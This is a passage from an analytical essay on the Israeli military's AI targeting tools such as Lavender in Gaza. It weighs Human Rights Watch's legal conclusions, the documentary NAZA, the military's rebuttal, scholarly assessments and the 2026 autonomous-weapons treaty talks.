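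Human Rights Watch (HRW) quotes the military's description of Lavender as a database, which has the same wording as the reply to the Guardian, but does not discuss the June 2024 paper. The omission is significant because the paper came out 12 weeks before HRW's document and addresses HRW's main concern, that officers might act on the tools' output without enough scrutiny. The military does not say what it changed in the 2026 update, so the current wording may differ from what HRW could have read.

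Journalists outside +972 Magazine have also reported doubts within the military. Years before October 2023, the most senior officers began fiercely debating the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to an investigation carried by the NZ Herald. This reporting makes the officers' complaints more credible, though it does not confirm the 20-second checks.

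### *NAZA* and the military's rebuttal

The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in September 2026, added testimony from someone who helped build Lavender. Time Out (2026) reports that one of the film's 24 anonymous soldiers designed the algorithm, which detects Hamas operatives through their phones. The National (2026) reports that an interviewee who helped develop Lavender felt "uncomfortable" about it, but said that someone else would have done it if he had not. The testimony supports HRW's description of Lavender as software that identifies suspects, and suggests that the military's term "database" is incomplete. It does not show whether Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning.

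Abraham directed the film with Rachel Szor, and the two wrote in +972 Magazine that they had already published some of its testimony in their investigations. The film is therefore not fully independent of the earlier reporting, and some of the 24 soldiers may be among the six officers in the 2024 article.

In its first response, on 11 September, the IDF said that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served in the military. On 24 September, i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reported a military official's claim that they had all worked in the first of seven stages of targeting. The official had not seen the whole film. The military could not have known this about the interviewees without knowing whether they had served. By 1 October, Ben Kimon reported, it was saying only that the interviewees "usually" referred to the early stages.

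According to the official, analysts gather and compare intelligence, then a separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target. Operational staff plan the strike, legal advisers review the plan, and a commander approves, restricts or rejects it. Staff check for new information just before the strike, and a separate unit assesses the results afterwards.

As with the evacuation estimates, this argument reasonably answers some claims about civilian deaths, because an analyst may not know what planners changed later. The official also suggested that the interviewee who described fixed limits on civilian deaths had confused them with the levels at which a more senior commander must approve a strike. Screen Daily (2026) describes the interviewees as people who supplied intelligence or technical expertise to those who ordered the strikes, which gives the military's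 argument some support.

The rebuttal is weaker on Lavender, because the military identifies its targets in the first two stages. Analysts who worked on those stages know how long they spent on each name, though they may not know how carefully the second officer checked their work. The later stages, as the official describes them, are mostly about how to carry out the strike and how many civilians it might kill. Unless new intelligence just before the strike revealed the mistake, a man whom the first two officers had wrongly identified as a member of Hamas could pass through the remaining stages. To find out how often this happened, outsiders would need the military's records of the thresholds it used and the suggestions its officers rejected.

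## The legal analysis and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Whether a strike informed by Lavender was lawful depends mainly on what officers did between seeing the score and approving the attack. Human Rights Watch did not know what they did in any particular case, so its legal conclusion is conditional.

### From software to an unlawful attack

Human Rights Watch (HRW) says the digital tools are not weapons. The laws of war still apply to their use, because those laws cover how a force chooses and checks its targets as well as what it fires at them. HRW identifies distinction and feasible precautions as the rules most at issue. If Israeli forces act on a tool's output "without sufficient scrutiny or any additional information", and the attack harms civilians, they violate the laws of war. HRW says this could amount to a war crime, and adds in its press release that war crimes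 require criminal intent.

HRW therefore does not find that any particular strike was unlawful. To reach that finding, it would have to show that officers relied on a tool, that they did not check its output enough and that the attack harmed civilians.

The condition about harm is stricter than the law. An attacker who skips feasible precautions breaks the rule even if the bomb kills only a fighter. But civilian deaths do not prove a violation, because an officer who did everything feasible to verify a target and made a reasonable mistake has not broken the rule.

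HRW's 2024 texts cite no articles for these rules, but its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions, cites several. Most come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also published a numbered list of the rules it considers customary law.

| Rule | Protocol I | ICRC list |
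|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from military targets | Articles 48 and 52 | Rules 1 and 7 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | Rules 11–12 |
| In case of doubt, treat as civilian | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | No separate rule |
| No excessive civilian harm | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 | Rule 14 |
| Take feasible precautions, including verification | Article 57 | Rules 15–18 |
| Review new weapons and methods before use | Article 36 | No separate rule |

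Israel has never joined Protocol I, but it is still bound by customary law, which comes from practices that states generally follow and accept as law and does not require a country's signature. The ICRC considers the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions customary both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups, so in its view they apply however a court classifies the war in Gaza. Israel accepts that it must follow these rules. Its absence from the treaty matters more for the presumption of civilian status and the review of new weapons, because states disagree about how far either is customary.

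### Doubt, labels and family homes

Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender reverses the presumption of civilian status by rating everyone, which puts the whole population under suspicion. Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat him as one. HRW compares Lavender to predictive policing. The comparison is only partly right, because rating a man does not change his legal status, and an officer violates the presumption when he attacks despite the doubt.

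The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The ICRC's study records Israel's view that the presumption for buildings applies only when a commander has significant doubt, not when there is a slight possibility of a mistake. Even if the same standard applies to people, the one in ten chance of error that the army's sample check reportedly found is hard to call slight.

The duty to verify makes the exact percentage of certainty less important. Suppose software marks 1,000 men, 100 of whom are civilians, and an hour spent reading the intelligence on each man would clear 80 of those civilians. If the army can attack the men as easily tomorrow as today, the extra hour is feasible and officers have to take it, even if 90 percent certainty would have been enough in an emergency. The hour is not feasible when the target is a rocket crew about to fire.

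HRW is right to object to the label "terrorist", but its reason is confusing. It says the label could expose someone to arrest or lethal attack without the evidence of criminal wrongdoing that international law requires. That standard applies to arrests and trials, but in war an army may attack an enemy fighter without proving that he has committed a crime. The better objection is that the laws of war have no targeting category called "terrorist". An attacker has to decide whether a person is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities, and a clerk in a Hamas ministry may be neither. Software trained to find people affiliated with Hamas can therefore mark civilians for attack even if it identifies every affiliation correctly.

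The legal analysis is simplest for power targets. Under Article 52, a building is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Intelligence analysts told journalists that the purpose of these attacks was to "lead civilians to put pressure on Hamas", which is a political effect on civilians and does not count as a military advantage. An attack could still be lawful if, for example, Hamas ran a command post on one floor. The command post would then be the legal reason for the attack, and the army would have to weigh the expected deaths on the other floors against the advantage of destroying it. Human Rights Watch therefore says that power targets are not an accepted legal concept, but it does not claim that every attack on one was illegal.

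Where's Daddy is harder to assess, because HRW accepts that an army may attack a valid target, such as a commander, at home. It says only that it is unclear whether the military considers the other legal requirements, including proportionality. HRW could have taken the point about precautions further. An attacker must choose means and methods, including the time and place of the attack, that minimise harm to civilians. If a militant leaves home alone every morning and the army can strike him on the road, waiting until he is back with his wife and five children is probably unlawful, even if the army considers six civilian deaths proportionate. If the army can find him only at home, the strike may satisfy this rule, but it must still be proportionate, which is difficult to satisfy when the target is a junior militant of little military importance.

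Proportionality is also the rule most relevant to the evacuation monitor, although HRW mostly discusses the tool under precautions. Lawyers judge proportionality by the harm a commander expected, not by how many people died. If the screen shows two people in a house with ten people inside, an attack can look proportionate. The commander may have a defence if he had good reason to trust the figure, but superiors who knew the figures were too low would not.

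### What HRW recommended

Human Rights Watch recommended that no targeting decision rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. The Israeli military could agree to this without changing anything, since its paper on data technologies already rules out using the tools as the sole basis for a target. An officer who listens to a recording to confirm that the target is a man has also technically relied on something besides Lavender. A more useful rule would specify what officers must check, for example by requiring evidence that the software did not use.

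HRW called for impartial investigations but did not say who should carry them out. The call for investigations was its more important recommendation, because investigators with access to the files on individual strikes could establish the facts that HRW's legal conclusion depends on.

### Assessments that go further

Other researchers have reached stronger conclusions, mostly by accepting the officers' testimony. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (April 2024), the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott reconciled the military's account with the officers' by arguing that the tools were designed to help analysts but became a way of validating targets. He also thinks they accelerated Israel's "collective revenge" against civilians in Gaza, a claim about motive that HRW does not make.

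Elliott supports this with the army's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time and finds it implausible that they could do so diligently. But on his numbers, each lawyer would have had almost 17 minutes per target. That is short for a decision about an occupied building, but it is 50 times the 20 seconds that one officer reported spending on each of Lavender's suggestions. Some of the targets may also have been sites, such as rocket launchers, that the army had examined before the war.

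A former US military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments below the article. He wrote that a lawyer does not have to review every target, that intelligence and operations staff work better together than apart, and that Elliott had treated anonymous testimony as fact. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent protection, so it could have taken more time over most targets. Cox is right that a shortage of lawyers does not prove a violation, but Elliott's reply is a good answer to the claim that the pace was unavoidable.

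Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, summarised her journal article, *The use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the law of targeting* (2025), in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point. Andersin says that a 20-second check of whether a target is male can never satisfy the principle of distinction. This is right if it was the only check on the man's identity, but it doesn't follow if a second officer had already examined the intelligence, as the military says its procedures require. She qualifies her broader conclusions with phrases such as "if this reporting is accurate", so they are about as conditional as HRW's.

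Andersin's post also discusses reports, which HRW's document leaves out, that Israeli forces scanned the faces of displaced Palestinians at checkpoints and used gunfire to force people through. She argues that this could breach Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which prohibits coercing protected people to obtain information. She also points out that facial recognition can at best identify someone, and cannot show whether he is a civilian or a fighter whom soldiers may no longer attack because he has surrendered.

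The strongest conclusion comes from Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international law researcher, and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview that September, *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), they explained their finding that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. They place the violation in the targeting system itself, whereas HRW would look for it in a strike that officers failed to check. They describe everyone who scores above the threshold as a target, which the military denies. If they are right, an army that knows the error rate also knows that it will attack civilians who have done nothing but resemble militants in the data. But if officers investigate each name properly, the score is only a lead. All intelligence contains errors, and a known error rate does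 not make an attack unlawful if officers take every feasible step to catch the mistakes.

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that an attack's legality can depend on whether commanders knew, or should have known, about the risk to civilians. Their main example is the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, before which analysts had reportedly warned for years that the target database was out of date. By the same reasoning, the Israeli army's sample check counts in its favour as a test of the software, but it also means that commanders cannot claim they were unaware of the errors.

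That still would not make every careless approval a war crime. A state can be responsible for failing to take precautions even if nobody meant to hit a civilian, but a court trying an officer must establish his state of mind. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who approved a name in 20 seconds, believing the man was a militant, may be hard to convict under that statute even if he was reckless.

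### Digital dehumanization

A person decides on each attack, so Human Rights Watch does not class the four tools as autonomous weapons, but it says they raise similar problems. It warns of opacity, overreliance on the tools, and "digital dehumanization", in which software reduces people to data points and so may make it easier to decide to harm them.

Some testimony supports this last claim. An officer who had used Lavender told the Guardian that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. But the officer in *NAZA* listened to families at home before approving strikes on them, so having far more than data points does not always prevent killing. Software may make killing easier for some people, but HRW offers no evidence of how large the effect is.

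### The treaty HRW wants

HRW had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade before its 2024 report on Gaza. It founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with six other organisations in October 2012, according to its submission to the UN (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and its employee Mary Wareham coordinated the campaign until 2021. The campaign now has more than 300 member organisations. HRW has also published over two dozen reports on autonomous weapons, most with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

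*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), another report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, sets out the treaty they want. The treaty would apply to policing as well as war and require states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban autonomous weapons that operate without such control and all autonomous weapons that target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons, such as some missile defences, if operators understood them, could intervene, and limited where and how long the weapons operated.

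The general duty of human control is the part most likely to cover Lavender. HRW and the clinic wrote it to cover the use of force rather than a type of weapon, so that it would include unforeseen technologies. Bombing a house is a use of force, and an officer who approves it after 20 seconds exercises very little control.

The ban would not cover Lavender. It applies only to autonomous weapons, which HRW describes as firing "without approval of or review by a human operator". The treaty would ban a system that sent a drone to kill whoever had the highest score, but not one that showed the name to an officer who approved every name he saw, even though the man with the highest score would be in the same danger from both.

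It is also unclear whether the general duty would apply by itself. HRW describes it partly as a guide to interpreting the rest of the treaty, and the treaty is about autonomous weapons. Governments that use decision-support systems would probably argue that the duty covers only those weapons. To close the gap, the drafters would have to state that the duty covers strikes a person has formally approved, and define what makes an approval meaningful.

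### The November 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. An expert group finished its work in September 2026 with a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The decision on negotiations then passed to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, scheduled for 16 to 20 November. Shortly before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

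The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened. At the start of the week, a majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Delegates worked through Friday night, and by about two in the morning the proposal was to negotiate an "instrument" whose legal force states would settle later. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. On Saturday 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Their talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

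The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But any one of these opponents can block an agreement under the convention's consensus rule.

HRW has long wanted a forum that decides by vote. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the UN General Assembly was more inclusive, and noted that at least two dozen countries outside the convention had attended a meeting there that May. Supporters could also write a treaty by themselves, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Israel, Russia and the United States have joined neither ban. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way would probably not bind Israel, even if its wording covered Lavender.

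### HRW's position on decision support since 2024

Human Rights Watch (HRW) now treats decision-support systems as a separate problem from autonomous weapons. It wrote its June 2026 briefing for a different set of UN talks, on military AI in general. The briefing excludes autonomous weapons because HRW has called for a treaty on those elsewhere. In it, HRW asks governments to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have rules that guarantee reliable data, traceable outputs and a pace that people can follow.

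This is much stricter than the 2024 recommendation, which accepted such tools as long as officers did not rely on them alone. It has a similar weakness, because an army can say that AI only supplies leads and is never "the basis" for a decision. The briefing deals better with speed. HRW argues that an army cannot choose a method that leaves little time for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse. Under that argument, a commander could not defend 20-second checks by saying his analysts had no more time, unless the enemy had caused the urgency.

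HRW's account of its earlier work has also become less cautious. In its 2024 press release, HRW said that the four tools "appear to rely on" faulty data. Its 2026 briefing says that HRW "documented" Israel's use of tools that rely on such data, citing only the two 2024 texts for this claim.
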